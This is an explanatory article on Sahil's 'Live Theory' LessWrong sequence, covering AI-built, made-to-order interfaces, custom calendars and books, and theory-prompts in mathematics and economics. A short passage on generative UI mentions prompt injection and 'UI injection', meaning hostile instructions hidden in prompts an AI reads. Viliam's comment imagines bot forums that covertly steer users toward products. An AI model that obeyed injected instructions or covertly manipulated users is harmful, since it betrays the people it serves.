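# Sahil's "Live Theory" sequence on LessWrong: the opening posts

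## "Taking Intelligence Seriously": the opening post and its argument

Live theory is a proposal about what could happen to theories, and to much else that people write once and pass on to many users, when artificial intelligence becomes cheap enough to run in the background of everything. Sahil introduced it in *Taking Intelligence Seriously* (2024), the first post in a sequence, or series of connected posts, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. On these two linked websites, researchers discuss the dangers of advanced AI and the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, called alignment.

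"Taking Intelligence Seriously" argues that ideas now spread by copying, with every user getting the same equation, web page or law and at most a few settings to adjust. If AI can cheaply rework the thing for each situation, its makers could pass on a rough version of their intent and let the AI settle the exact form at the point of use. Sahil later broke the reasoning into steps. Scaling anything today depends on replicating a fixed structure. For a short period AI will be only mildly creative, but its cost, delay and error rate will fall, so people will adopt it widely. Even mildly creative AI can turn an informal instruction, such as a prompt, into a formal one, such as code. AI can therefore build structure on demand to fit local needs, without everyone having to agree on one structure. The argument doesn't require AI to stay only mildly creative, but it does require the error rate to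 fall a long way, because errors in made-to-order forms can differ from user to user, which makes them harder to notice than an error everybody shares.

Sahil prefers the word "adaptivity" to "intelligence". It means the capacity to respond fittingly to circumstances, and it keeps the discussion clear of endless questions about what intelligence really is. An "artefact" is anything that research or design produces and passes on, including papers, theories, code, interfaces, laws and norms. (The British spelling is deliberate. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had just begun using "artifact" for something else.)

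Sahil's background is in agent foundations, the part of alignment research that studies what goal-directed systems are in general, often using mathematics. In *High Actuation Spaces*, which sets out the wider research programme, Sahil gives an email address at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing centre of that work. A collaborator's funding request, *Collaborating with Sahil K to develop a DAG formalism to express instrumentality*, described Sahil as formerly of MIRI and as a research lead at AI Safety Camp, which ran the project in 2024.

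The post is an edited transcript of a talk that Sahil first gave at an effective altruism event, with slides made the same day, and repeated two days later to a listener called Steve, whose interruptions stay in. Sahil published it while staying at CEEALAR, a residence in Blackpool, England, for people doing this sort of work. Sahil thanks the alignment researcher Abram Demski, in whose company the ideas took shape, though almost none of the content is Demski's. Sahil also thanks PIBBSS, a research programme that looks to living and social systems for insight into AI, and MIRI's agent foundations team, after about two years of meetings. The post reads like speech, quick and allusive, with friends' objections in the footnotes and many promises of later detail. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who later gave Sahil money, commented on the work as a whole in *ricraz's Shortform*, where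 he writes as ricraz. He credited Sahil with one of the most ambitious and philosophically coherent visions of AI's future, but remained confused about how likely the current plans were to bring it about.

### Two ways to miss what is coming

One way to fail to take intelligence seriously is to dismiss AI as just software that we can turn off, a mistake Sahil thinks is much less common than it used to be. Insiders make the other mistake when they accept that superintelligence may arrive but look at little else. Sahil recalls that the writer Vernor Vinge coined "technological singularity" for the point beyond which nobody can predict. Anyone who focuses only on that point has an excuse to stop thinking about the years before it. Steve suggested that the middle ground matters if AI improves gradually, which the field calls slow takeoff, and Sahil accepted the phrase without much enthusiasm.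 A footnote in a later revision of *Taking Intelligence Seriously* describes a different picture, "lazy or mentally ill AI".

*High Actuation Spaces* argues the complaint about insiders more fully. Researchers who distrust today's systems as a guide to superintelligence reason instead about idealised stand-ins, such as a perfectly coherent agent or an optimiser without limits. Sahil objects to how they take the limit, and uses money as an illustration. As money went from cows to coins to credit cards to cryptocurrency, its physical carrier got thinner at each step. A graph of the carrier's thickness falls until it seems almost to reach zero, while a graph of its thinness, the reciprocal, climbs towards infinity, which no finite number of steps will reach. Both graphs are accurate. The error, which Sahil calls a "chart slip", is to see the short distance left on the first graph and conclude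 that money will soon need no carrier at all.

"High actuation" is Sahil's name for the region near such a limit, where turning an intention into a result takes very little effort and time, but still some. An everyday example is imagination. When people imagine a laptop painted with zebra stripes, their neurons physically rearrange to produce the image almost at once. Sahil expects AI to make more of the outside world behave this way. Live theory is the part of the programme that deals with research.

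The money example works against treating the limit as a forecast, but it doesn't affect results that also hold approximately on the way there. Sahil grants that taking the limit is sometimes fine. The opening post asserts that the usual simplifications "don't decay gracefully" but gives no example of one failing. A list of the standard results about ideal agents, showing which ones break down for systems that are very capable but not ideal, would settle the matter.

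In the talk, Sahil says the insiders overlook "opportunities from moderately capable mindlike entities at scale", and he explains a shorter version of the phrase word by word. "Opportunities" emphasises what people could do, before turning to risk. A footnote defends this emphasis by criticising some new AI safety organisations that plan on ten years before the danger arrives, yet make no allowance for AI changing how they do research within three to five. The inconsistency is real, and one can accept this point without accepting the rest of the sequence. "Moderate" means roughly as intelligent as the language models of 2024 seemed, and somewhat beyond. "Intelligence" means adaptivity, and "at scale" means cheap, abundant and everywhere.

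Sahil explains that last term with an analogy. People who knew only the telegraph could tell that sending messages over long distances was exciting, but hardly any of them prepared for jobs that depend on video calls, or for children who do all their schooling remotely. A video call is in a way the same type of technology as the telegraph, since both send messages, but cost and delay fell, bandwidth and fidelity rose, and many more people joined. Sahil asks what happens when adaptivity is built into infrastructure as thoroughly as Wi-Fi has been.

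The comparison supports the modest conclusion that a large enough fall in cost can change what a technology is for, and that when it does, a forecast of "the same, only cheaper" will miss most of what matters. It doesn't help predict which changes will come. Sahil chose the pair already knowing the outcome, and a telegraph clerk who knew the same principle could not have used it to predict remote schooling rather than any number of things that never happened. Calling the two technologies the same type is also somewhat loose, because a moving picture of a face differs from a telegram in more than cost. The analogy is therefore no evidence for the particular interfaces that Sahil goes on to describe. TJ, an early reader, had a different worry, that Sahil only hints at the largest change, the one in human thought and intellectual work.

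Despite the word "moderate," Sahil intends to extrapolate a long way, but about infrastructure. Most talk of the far future imagines a single dominant AI, and Sahil thinks this is because one central thing is easier to picture than adaptivity spread through everything.

### The latecomer's meeting

Sahil's first sketch of that future concerns interfaces. It has six "pillars": tailor-made media; live interoperation, which translates between people's different versions of a thing; live differential privacy, which disguises whatever each person wants hidden; recording and representatives, which let a person's data stand in for them; live storage, which brings back notes when they are relevant to the current work; and telic reliability with live attribution, which tracks purposes and credit. When Steve asked whether he was supposed to be following all of that, Sahil answered "Definitely not"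 and said it was a trailer.

Sahil first illustrates interoperation with two friends who each watch a film made only for them. An AI translates what one friend took from their film into remarks relevant to the other friend's film, so the two can still talk. In a comment that Sahil reproduces, Demski found the example of a meeting far more convincing. People judge meetings by their usefulness, but they associate films with warmth and company, so readers are more likely to recoil from the idea of friends who haven't seen the same film.

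In the meeting example, you join a video call ten minutes late. Today an AI summary can catch you up. Sahil's version generates a short imitation of the part you missed, which you watch before entering the real call. Then Alice, a colleague, mentions a detail that the imitation skipped. The system takes you out of the call, a generated Alice recaps the detail, and you return. Meanwhile, a replica of you has been attending since the start. You watch what it did and object to a remark you would never have made. The system then moves everyone else into a simulated meeting where your replica takes the remark back, which brings the whole group back in sync.

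Sahil expects this to feel smooth, and compares it to a drone's stabiliser, which keeps flight steady by making rapid small corrections. But a stabiliser has sensors that measure tilt and a definite level to return to. No instrument measures whether a latecomer has understood Alice, or whether Alice would accept the words her double has just spoken in her name. Some error is tolerable in the first half of the example, where the latecomer gets a better summary at the right moment, because the latecomer can always ask. Error is harder to tolerate in the second half, because others may have made decisions based on your replica's remark by the time you reject it. Sahil remarks that the line between the real and the constructed makes less and less sense in such a meeting, and presents this as a gain, but people who have to answer for what they agreed to would want the line kept clear.

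### Four definitions and four gates

Interfaces are a side track in the talk. The main subject is research, and Sahil defines live theory four times over, each time moving the emphasis:

1. Live theory is adaptive theories.
2. More importantly, it is artefacts of any kind whose adaptivity goes beyond formal variables and parameters.
3. More importantly still, it is protocols for exchanging such artefacts. Sahil calls the artefacts "postformal", meaning that they mix formal and informal content and take a definite form only in use. People could take the protocols for granted and attend to making and using things, and the protocols need not be fixed themselves.
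4. Really, it is "lending spirit" to a community of research able to look after this exchange, so that people together become more sensitive to living beings in a world full of AI.

The second of these has most of the intellectual content, since it is the claim that something can vary from case to case in a way that a formula with adjustable values cannot. That claim could be checked. The fourth is a statement of purpose, with no criterion for telling whether a community has succeeded. It also doesn't follow from the second, since a reader could accept that AI can adapt theories in new ways and still doubt that people will grow more caring as a result.

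Sahil worries that readers will mistake live theory for something they already know, most likely "autoformalization", the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into a language that a computer can check. The goal of autoformalization is the formal version, whereas in live theory what people share stays partly informal and the AI produces a formal version for one occasion. Sahil also rejects the label "automating alignment research", because people tend to associate "automation" with numbly running a script. The word also covers the state of a dancer in full flow, who isn't deliberating either but is more alert than usual. With heavy reservations, Sahil accepts a comparison to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which people and AI assistants together train better assistants, round after round. Live theory would apply the same bootstrapping to research methods.

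A reader has to pass four "gates" to reach the full proposal. The first is whether live theory is possible, or even conceivable. The second is whether it is bearable: Sahil holds that theory has always worked this way, that mathematics already rests on more informal understanding than its admirers like to admit, and that some people will find this hard to bear. The third is whether it is desirable, meaning what new ways of working it would open up. The fourth is whether it is necessary, and Sahil places the connection to dangers from highly adaptive AI here.

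Sahil separates the gates so that critics can say which claim they reject, since "this is impossible" and "this is undesirable" call for different replies. This is sensible with an idea this diffuse. Sahil also wants the gates to make a natural path through the material, and admits that the two aims conflict, so that "bearable" and "desirable" overlap. Although Sahil does not say so, the separation also lets people test the second gate without any AI, because it is a claim about mathematics as people practise it now.

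### What came after

Sahil said that the first three posts would together present the talk, and that the second would cover the first two gates. The opening post ends with two questions: whether generalizing must mean putting in a variable and filling it later, and what generalization is for. The second post was to start from these.

That post does not seem to have appeared. These are the titles that did:

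- *Taking Intelligence Seriously*, mid-2024.
- *Live Machinery: An Interface Design Philosophy for Wholesome AI Futures*, autumn 2024, which began as an invitation to a workshop in Blackpool that November.
- *The Logistics of Distribution of Meaning: Against Epistemic Bureaucratization*, late 2024. Sahil calls it the "minus-first post", since it supplies groundwork for the others.
- *Sufficiently Decentralized Intelligence is Indistinguishable from Synchronicity*, probably early 2025.

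As of June 2026, none of the later titles on Sahil's user page is about the gates. The revised version of *Taking Intelligence Seriously* links to the *Logistics* and *Live Machinery* posts, so Sahil must have edited it after they came out, but it still lists the gates as the next topic. It also lists as upcoming a post on risk, for which Sahil added a long abstract, and one on "live governance". For the risk material, Sahil instead directs readers to a separate paper, *Substrate-Sensitive AI-risk Management*, and the newest title on the user page belongs to a series with a similar name, *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*. Other people have explained the main idea, including a forum member whose two-part introduction begins with *The effectiveness of systematic thinking*. But Sahil's four-stage case, which ends with a safety argument, is still only an outline.

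The opening post received three comments in 2024. One reader was looking forward to the next instalment. Another answered the closing question by saying that generalization isn't *for* anything, though it lets an agent get results from limited experience. The third comment, by the user Viliam, is long and much darker.

Viliam agrees with Sahil that people argue about superhuman AI and ignore what human-level or weaker AI could do if it were cheap enough. One of Viliam's examples is a rumour that someone made a lot of money by having an AI write thousands of e-books and selling them on Amazon. The books were probably mediocre but not an obvious scam. Viliam also expects freelancers to pass their programming and art jobs to an AI and keep the fee. Doctors and financial advisers will listen to a client, silently type the question into an AI, and charge $100 an hour for reading out the answer.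 A would-be artist could post deliberately bad AI pictures now, let them slowly improve, and later use that record to sell "hand made" work. Talking fridges and toys will also watch, report and advertise. The most extreme example is a private "Matrix", a web forum on which everyone but you is a bot. The bots are interesting, flirt with you, build a conspiracy theory out of whatever you upvote, and occasionally nudge you towards a product or a party. Once a year, hired people play the other members at a meetup.

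Much of what Viliam predicts uses technology that Sahil also proposes. The forum of bots is tailor-made media, and the AI that phones your parents for you, another of Viliam's predictions, resembles Sahil's replica that attends the meeting for you. Both also allude to The Matrix. Sahil writes of the meeting that you will "only occasionally need to rebel against this matrix". But the AI in Sahil's examples serves the people it connects, while in Viliam's it serves whoever is paying, without the user's knowledge.

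The low costs that both pictures assume would make it easier to attend to people's wishes but also easier to exploit them, so they favour neither picture, and Sahil's needs some further argument about ownership, incentives or design. Sahil has since granted, in reply to another reader, that abuse, isolation and dependence could soar. In the opening post, Sahil acknowledges that the interfaces may sound "nauseating, atomizing, and terrifying", and answers that the programme's key concern is how to cultivate "wise and lasting friendship" in a world full of constructed things. That describes a good outcome, but it doesn't explain why a company that could make money from Viliam's forum would build Sahil's meeting instead.

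## Calendars, books and websites made to order

Sahil's examples of made-to-order things all rest on his opening argument that cheap AI can build a structure when people need it, instead of giving everyone the same one. A mass email, for instance, is a template with a space for the name, but AI could write each recipient a separate message. Sahil calls this autostructuring in *Live Machinery*. The cheap AI that makes it possible is "attentive infrastructure", because it gives each case attention that previously only a person with spare time could give.

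In late 2024 Sahil admitted that AI might take minutes and a lot of money to build a custom interface, and would do it unreliably without feedback. In these cases he assumes that building one will someday take no longer than opening a web page.

The smallest example is a text style. Word processors offer bold, italic and underline, and people rarely wonder why those three. You can invent an "overline" style on your own machine that puts a line above words, but you can't expect it to work when you paste it into a Google document, because neither the program nor most fonts support it. If everyone who opened your document had to install your style, and you had to install theirs, the format would soon fill up with other people's preferences. In Sahil's version, you tell the AI that you like overlines, and a colleague tells it that they like underlines. The AI shows each of you the style you prefer,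 so neither of you has to adopt the other's format.

This works as long as the line is only decoration. If your colleague already underlines book titles, your converted overlines look the same as those underlines, and when the document comes back with new underlines, the AI has to decide which to turn into overlines. In arithmetic, a line over a digit can mean that the digit repeats forever, so changing it to an underline changes the number. A good AI would probably notice most of these problems. An ordinary program would avoid confusing the marks by storing a hidden label for each one, which would be a small piece of shared structure.

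### Meeting without a shared week

Sahil's boldest example, from the later post on synchronicity, does away with the common calendar. Today everyone uses the same week and hours, and scheduling programs such as Calendly let people offer slots within them. Sahil mentions a webcomic that replaces seven 24-hour days with six 28-hour ones, but even that schedule keeps the standard 168-hour week. He wants communities to be able to keep time by the moon, the monsoon or the migration of whales, and still arrange meetings with outsiders.

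Each person sends out what Sahil calls a prayer, an honest message about what they hope for that doesn't specify how the AI should bring it about. You might say that you are in a season for meeting people, which lasts several weeks and follows your moods. Someone else might say that important meetings should come before meals. The AI finds that the two prayers fit and leads you both to a meeting, in person or online, that feels like luck.

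Sahil raises the obvious objection himself, that you have a flight to catch and the pilot has to turn up on time. He answers that cheap intelligence can create structure between two parties on demand, without their having anything in common. This is plausible for two people arranging lunch but not for a flight, because the passengers, the crew, the control tower and the connecting flights all have to coordinate on the same instant. The AI could tell one passenger to leave home after the second tide and another to leave at eleven, but it would have to work out both from one departure time. Even for the lunch, the AI has to place your season and the other person's mealtimes on one timeline to discover that they overlap.

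So the shared time is still there, and users just no longer have to look at it. That could be well worth having, but Sahil makes the larger claim that the match needs no shared foundation of time coordinates. His example of a precise prayer is accepting invitations to dance only if your heart has stayed under 90 beats per minute between two cold showers, and this condition depends on the minute, a highly standardized unit.

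Elsewhere Sahil concedes that control systems can matter for logistics and security, that some digital material has to stay solid, and that people sometimes want to give exact specifications. He objects only to letting such things take up all our attention. His design principles also limit variety: an AI that sorts a group's messages into personal channels may use only five categories with four channels each. He doesn't say how to tell in advance which things should stay solid. The flight suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the case for fixing a value grows with the number of people who must act on it together and with the harm a mismatch would do.

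### Books and websites from prompts

A printed textbook gives every reader the same text, and an e-book also lets them choose the font size. With a book-prompt, an economist would write down the results and the intuitions behind them, but leave the language, examples and style open. Readers would add their backgrounds and preferences, such as a wish for humor. The AI would then write each of them a whole book, so they wouldn't have to keep asking it questions. One reader might get a basic course with examples from history and art, and another a refresher aimed at finance, so the economist would no longer have to write for an average reader.

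Sahil thinks those two readers can still discuss the book because the AI can translate comments on one version into comments on the other. Suppose your note says that the chapter on trade ignores workers who lose their jobs. The AI finds the matching passage in your friend's version and attaches the note there. This could work well for ideas that both versions contain. But if your friend's version has a paragraph on job losses that the AI left out of yours, your complaint is fair only about your copy, and an AI meant to keep the conversation smooth could easily hide that from both of you. With a printed book, you could both check the same page. Sahil does offer a way back to common ground, as friends with different versions of a film can decide to watch the same one or drag a slider until theirs are almost identical.

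It is less clear who is responsible for the missing paragraph. The economist never chose to omit it, the reader never asked for that, and the company running the AI could say that it only filled in what the other two had left open. Sahil calls for fine-grained credit, so that people whose feedback improves a product get a share of the revenue, but his principles don't cover blame. Keeping the economist's prompt, each reader's text and a log of the translations would let somebody trace the mistake, but it would also bring back a fixed record that everyone has to accept.

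The website case has the same parts, except that the two sides may want different things. Today a server sends the same files to every visitor, who can switch to a dark theme or install a plugin. GreaterWrong, an alternative LessWrong reader, offers more choice, but it is a whole project devoted to one site. In Sahil's version the server holds a prompt that covers access to its database, a suggested layout, important information, caveats and terms. Visitors have their own prompts, in which they might ask for curved, mostly minimal designs and include a CV and the code of some favourite sites. An AI in the browser combines the two prompts into a page made only for that pairing. If a shopper who likes curves visits a television shop, the AI might keep the screens rectangular and round off their corners.

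A visitor and a shop can compromise more easily on the corners of a page than on a returns policy. The visitor wants a minimal page, the shop wants customers to read its caveats, and Sahil gives no rule for whose preference takes priority. He also counts it as a virtue that nobody can quite say whether the visitor or the host is producing the site, which becomes awkward if the page shows a wrong price. The shop should mark its prices and terms as text to show unchanged, which fits Sahil's idea of mixing formal and informal content.

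### Why the AI stays in the background

In all these cases the AI works between people. Sahil stresses this because readers tend to come away excited about talking to the AI instead. He compares the AI to the internet during a video call, which you notice only when it fails. He considers chatbots the laziest design, and the workshop invitation jokes that anyone who brings one "will be disqualified and blackmailed". He objects that a chatbot lets you ask anything, which leaves you to work out what the tool should have been, and that it imitates a person.

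Sahil illustrates the difference with building regulations. The lazy version is a chatbot that answers questions about the existing code. In the live version, the regulator sets an objective, for example that 90% of new houses should withstand a once-in-a-century disaster, and the AI checks a builder's plans against it for the specific area. Autonomous agents have the opposite problem, because they leave people too little to contribute. In Sahil's rough division of labour, people start a piece of work, AI takes it from 1 to 90 on a scale of 100, and people finish it.

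If people don't notice that an AI is altering their messages, they won't check what it changes. In another of Sahil's examples, you send an explosive animated reaction to a friend who prefers a sober messaging service, and the AI delivers something in between. You believe your friend has seen how excited you are, and your friend believes you were mildly pleased. With a human interpreter, you would both know that somebody was interpreting. In *Live Conversational Threads*, an account of one of the project's prototypes, Adiga also wants the AI in the background, but adds that it is extremely important for some people to keep inspecting how it works. A button that shows the original message would also help.

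Sahil proposes "opportunity modeling" as a way to choose among possible designs. A threat model fixes some assumptions so that people can discuss a danger together, and an opportunity model does the same for something good. Each proposal goes on a chart whose horizontal axis is adaptivity, meaning how intelligent the machines have to be for the idea to work. Because AI keeps improving, this axis can roughly be read as time. The vertical axis is adoption, meaning how many people have to take the idea up. A tool you build for yourself sits low on this axis and a change in culture sits high. The area below the horizontal axis is for technologies that people might do well to reject.

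Sahil's favourite region is the top middle, where the AI is only moderately capable but a great many people use it. He argues that nobody can predict the next breakthrough in machine learning, but people can shape what they adopt together. The made-to-order website belongs in this region, because a server's prompt and the browsers that can read it are useless without each other. Sahil recalls the small programs people downloaded to Nokia phones from half-shady websites, before app stores made it normal to build a large company around an app.

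The chart leaves out the error rate, though most of the cases above depended on it. Rounding corners and setting a departure time could need equally intelligent machines and equally many users, but one mistake in twenty is tolerable when rounding corners and not when setting a departure time. A later call for volunteers partly fixes this by treating efficiency, which includes cost, speed and errors, as a separate axis from intelligence.

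### Workshops and prototypes

Sahil and a colleague ran two trial hackathons, one online and one in person, before the six-day workshop in Blackpool in November 2024. Sahil, in *[AI Safety Workshop @ EA Hotel] Autostructures*, asked for $17,815 towards the workshop and raised $8,555. In one planned exercise, participants would practise using technology that didn't exist yet by speaking wishes, such as "make this section of the recording private", for some later AI to carry out. An organiser afterwards reported that the workshop had concluded successfully. Its goals had included validating some of the hypotheses behind live theory.

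Autostructures then became a project at AI Safety Camp from January to April 2025, with sixteen people including leads and facilitators. According to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, the teams first designed interfaces and then applied the same principles to causal loop diagrams, which show how things influence one another in feedback loops. One team drew these diagrams from conversations, a second combined existing ones, and a third looked for context-dependent ways to modify them. The fourth worked on a wiki that would give each reader a personal view and use their feedback to improve the original, which makes it the project most similar to the book-prompt.

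The organisers later counted ten interface prototypes. In *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025*, Prasad sought $30,000 for some participants to live together and develop three of the prototypes, and Richard Ngo gave $15,000. Adiga's tool follows the tangents in a conversation, another helps people spot AI text that is only superficially relevant, and the third, Soloware, is a platform for sharing ways of viewing a text. All three could be useful, but none is the calendar or the website with two prompts.

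*Sculpted Interaction*, from a later round of the camp, describes a tool that breaks an argument into separate claims and has AI draft a checkable version of each for the user to correct. The tool's builder finds it helpful, but reports that the translation into machine-checkable code often fails, that the tool doesn't always divide the argument finely enough, and that large requests get expensive.

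*AI Alignment and Interfaces* describes a much slower way of making software to order, which Groundless Alignment, the organisation Sahil founded, has taken up. A trained practitioner sits with a client, watches how they work, and changes or builds software for them. One client had hundreds of open browser tabs serving as reminders and reading lists. Over five sessions they redirected what flowed into the browser and built an extension that archives and sorts tabs with one click. The practice supports Sahil's claim about cost, since a practitioner with no formal engineering background can now build a working interface in a single session. But the organisation doesn't want to leave the job to an AI agent, because an agent that isn't part of how the client lives "scales mismatch". That objection also applies to the calendar and the website, where no practitioner is present to catch a bad fit.

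### Interfaces generated on request

The strongest evidence for the forecast comes from outside Sahil's circle. In November 2025, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues announced in *Generative UI* (user interface) that Google's Gemini app would write a new interactive page for each request. The AI Mode of Google's search engine would do the same for paying subscribers in the United States. They point out that explaining the body's microbes to a five-year-old takes different features, as well as different content, from explaining them to an adult.

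Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) tested the system in the accompanying paper, *Generative UI*. They sampled 100 prompts from a site where people compare chatbots, dropped eight, and had raters choose between pairs of results. The raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted chat answer 83% of the time, and to the top Google search result 90% of the time. Pages that freelance web developers made for the same prompts beat the generated ones 50% to 35%, with the rest ties, and beat the top search result 91% of the time. People apparently liked having a page made for their question, whoever made it, which supports Sahil's belief that copying one page for everyone leaves a lot to be desired. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, likewise found that people preferred generated interfaces to chat, by up to 72%, which fits his low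 opinion of chatbots.

The error rate also fell, as Sahil predicted. On the same kind of prompts, 60% of outputs from the weakest of the older Gemini models had errors, as did 29% from the next, but none from Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3 did. Leviathan and colleagues still warn of occasional faults in the code. A page often takes a minute or two to generate, or about half that if the user starts using it before it is finished. For now, that is much closer to the "minutes" Sahil complained of in 2024 than to the time it takes to open a website. The raters looked at saved pages, so they never had to wait.

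Google's system also leaves out the part of the forecast that Sahil cares about most. Only the user makes a wish, and the people whose websites the model searches contribute no prompt of their own. If two users receive different pages about fractals, the system doesn't translate between the pages. Users also reach these pages through a chatbot app or a search box.

To connect different companies' software through generated interfaces, developers have so far written more fixed structure. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* describes shared protocols such as AG-UI, which links the part of a program the user sees to the AI agent behind it. Another protocol, MCP Apps, lets an outside service show its own interface in a sealed frame inside an AI product. The service keeps its own look, so a visitor's taste for curves would not change anything in the frame. Sealing the frame makes sense, because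 Google Cloud also warns of "UI injection", which grows out of prompt injection, the trick of hiding hostile instructions in text that an AI reads. If a website were mixed from two strangers' prompts, either prompt could contain such instructions.

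## Mathematics without a single fixed formula

Sahil ended the opening post by asking what generalization is for, and whether it has to mean putting in a variable and filling it in later. His later posts answer that generalization is for applying an insight in settings that the person who had it never saw. Using a variable is one way to do this, and the alternative is to write an informal statement that an AI turns into a new formula for each setting.

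Sahil makes the same argument about mathematics that he makes about websites. General theories now convey insights mostly through formulas with parameters, which are quantities the user can set. These formulas are fixed structures, so if AI can build structure on demand, people can share insights without sharing an equation. Sahil calls this "postformal substitution". It replaces an informal "theory-prompt" with an entire formalism, much as ordinary substitution replaces a letter with a number.

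### One formula or many

Sahil's example is power, a word that many disciplines use but none defines for all the others. He doesn't work the example out, but existing measures show what he has in mind. Economists often measure a firm's market power with the Lerner index, (P − C)/P, where P is the price and C is the cost of making one more unit. Ordinary substitution gives a score of 0.4 for a firm with a price of $10 and a cost of $6, and 0.05 for one with a price of $20 and a cost of $19.

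Now suppose three parties on a council have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The council has no price or cost to put into the Lerner index. A political scientist might count the winning alliances that would lose if a given party left, which is the idea behind the Banzhaf index. The largest party is essential to three alliances and each of the others to one, so the party with 1 vote has as much power as the party with 49. Both indices roughly measure how badly other people need you. A theory-prompt would contain that idea, with some hints and caveats, and the AI would write one index for the market and another for the council. Sahil wants this step to take milliseconds and be as reliable as setting x = 5 in an equation.

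People already adapt ideas in this way, as the two indices show, so the new part of the proposal is doing it faster and with less effort. Fixed formulas are also more flexible than the Lerner index suggests. The Shapley value in game theory averages what a player adds to a coalition over every order in which the players could join, and it applies to both votes and profits. A variable can even stand for a whole structure. Mathematicians define a group as any collection with a rule for combining its members that satisfies a few axioms, and this definition covers both the hours on a clock and the turns and flips of a square.

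A theorem about groups holds for everything that satisfies the group axioms, including groups nobody has thought of yet. This generality is the main thing people would lose with a theory-prompt. A theorem about the Lerner index doesn't apply to the Banzhaf index, even if the same sentence inspired both, so somebody has to check each new formalism from scratch.

### Cars, dents and definitions

Sahil's mildest example is notation. He watched a calculus video from 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's YouTube channel, with someone who knew very little mathematics. Sanderson uses a moving car to make rates of change intuitive, then switches to the standard symbols. Sahil wonders why he doesn't keep using the car as a symbol, and concludes that it's because viewers will have to read other people's calculus. Sahil thinks some standard symbols survive only because everyone already uses them. The minus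 sign, for example, is symmetric even though 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 differ, so an asymmetric sign would better remind people that the order matters. If AI translated between notations, each class could invent its own and still read everybody else's mathematics.

Search-and-replace could swap symbols one for one without AI, but the new symbols may lack features that help people remember and use the mathematics. The standard dy/dx looks like a fraction, which helps students remember the chain rule, dz/dx = dz/dy × dy/dx, because the dy seems to cancel. A car symbol would lose that hint, and it would confuse anyone who wanted the rate at which a circle's area grows with its radius, where nothing has to travel. Sahil calls custom notation an easy warm-up for custom mathematics, but even here a translation can preserve a theorem while making it harder to use.

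Sahil taught another friend about convexity. A textbook would begin with the definition: a set is convex if, for any two points x and y in it and any number t from 0 to 1, the point tx + (1 − t)y is also in it. This means that the straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. Sahil regards a definition as the answer to a question, and he wanted his friend to consider the question first. He gave her a Bongard problem, a puzzle with some shapes on the left and others on the right. The solver looks for a simple sentence that distinguishes the two sides. She proposed sentences and he asked questions about them, contributing his own ideas only when she was stuck or too sure of herself. She also chose the names. If she had called convex shapes "bouba" and the others "kiki", he would have used those words for the rest of the lesson.

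This sounds like excellent teaching, and one teacher can't do it for a thousand students. But a student might decide that bouba shapes are the ones without dents. A flat ring has no dents in its outer edge, yet a line across its hole leaves the shape. A tutor who knows the definition can show the student the ring, while one with only a feeling for bouba might accept the student's answer. The lesson is therefore a good argument for tailoring how each student reaches a definition, but it gives no reason for two students to reach different definitions.

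### Intuition that comes after rigour

Sahil cites the mathematician Terence Tao as evidence that mathematics is already partly informal. Tao describes a "post-rigorous" stage, at which mathematicians work largely by intuition and turn it into a rigorous argument when they need one. Sahil complains that this intuition gets no recognition as mathematics in its own right. Researchers publish the proof, but the way of thinking that produced it passes mostly from supervisor to student.

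He also wants to redefine "autoformalization." He argues that turning a written proof into code for a proof checker makes something already formal even more formal. He would rather use the word for an AI that listens to researchers talk and drafts the definitions they are struggling to articulate. He considers finding definitions the deeper work because a good one shortens the theorems and proofs that follow, and he thinks even Tao has been enthusiastic about AI assistants only as help with lemmas, the smaller results on the way to a theorem.

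The mathematicians Tao describes can convert their intuitions into rigorous arguments because they learned the rigorous version first. "High-dimensional spheres are spiky" is a typical post-rigorous statement. In ten dimensions, a ball fills about 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it, whereas a circle fills 79% of its square. An expert who hears "spiky" remembers facts like this, but a beginner could reasonably conclude that parts of the sphere stick out, although every point on it is the same distance from the centre. If AI spread the phrase widely without the training behind it, many people would have a vivid image but no way to tell when it misleads. An AI might supply the missing facts, but it would then be supplying the formal mathematics.

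### One idea about inflation

Sahil's strongest example from published research is in economics. In *Inflation is Conflict*, Lorenzoni and Werning (2023) argue that the most immediate cause of inflation is disagreement over relative prices. Sahil reports that they do calculations in many models that incorporate this insight, rather than presenting one unified model.

The first half of the paper fits his description well. Lorenzoni and Werning imagine two people, one with apples and one with bananas, who have no money and nothing that keeps until tomorrow. They barter at posted prices, which are numbers in a common unit. They take turns setting a price, and each price stands for two periods. Each person wants their own fruit to be worth more than the other's, so on their turn they go above the other's last price. Neither keeps the advantage for long, but prices rise forever. The model has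 an exact solution for one simple kind of preference: if a 1% higher relative price cuts purchases by 2%, each new price is about 59% above the last. Prices also keep rising in versions where chance decides who buys, or where the two people have different tastes. When traders meet strangers at random, the inflation they expect also matters.

In the second half, however, Lorenzoni and Werning build one general framework. Firms reset prices and workers reset wages at random times. Firms aim for a real wage (a wage measured by what it buys) of f, and workers aim for g. If these aims stay constant, inflation settles at ab/(a + b) × (g − f), where a and b are the average numbers of price and wage resets per year. For example, if both sides reset once a year and workers want a real wage 4% higher than firms do, prices and wages both rise by about 2% a year. When the two sides agree, the real wage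 may still have to adjust, but prices and wages can't rise together.

The framework leaves f and g open for more specific models to fill in, such as an account of trade unions or of how people search for jobs. This makes f and g variables, even if a whole model takes their place. Sahil quotes the paper's conclusion that the conflict view "sits on top of most models". In the April 2023 version, the same passage adds that specific models do their part "by endogenizing conflict", which means calculating the disagreement from something else. A July 2023 revision is even further from Sahil's reading. In it, Lorenzoni and Werning extend the framework from one price and one wage to any number of connected sectors, and they deliberately take no position on where people's aims come from.

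So the paper supports using several models, but it supports live theory only a little. A verbal idea does connect the fruit traders to the general framework, which is consistent with Sahil's view that an insight can be broader than any one formalization of it. But the economists chose and solved each model themselves, and the most general result comes from the kind of parameters he hopes to get beyond.

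### What standard systems cost

The two-part introduction to live theory by another forum member explains why formulas became so dominant. Before the scientific revolution, a metalworker or a painter could learn a great deal, but others needed years of apprenticeship to learn the same things. Formal systems let one person combine thoughts into longer arguments, and let strangers build on the result without knowing where it came from. People could also check their reasoning against the rules instead of running an experiment, since a step that leads to 0 = 1 must be wrong.

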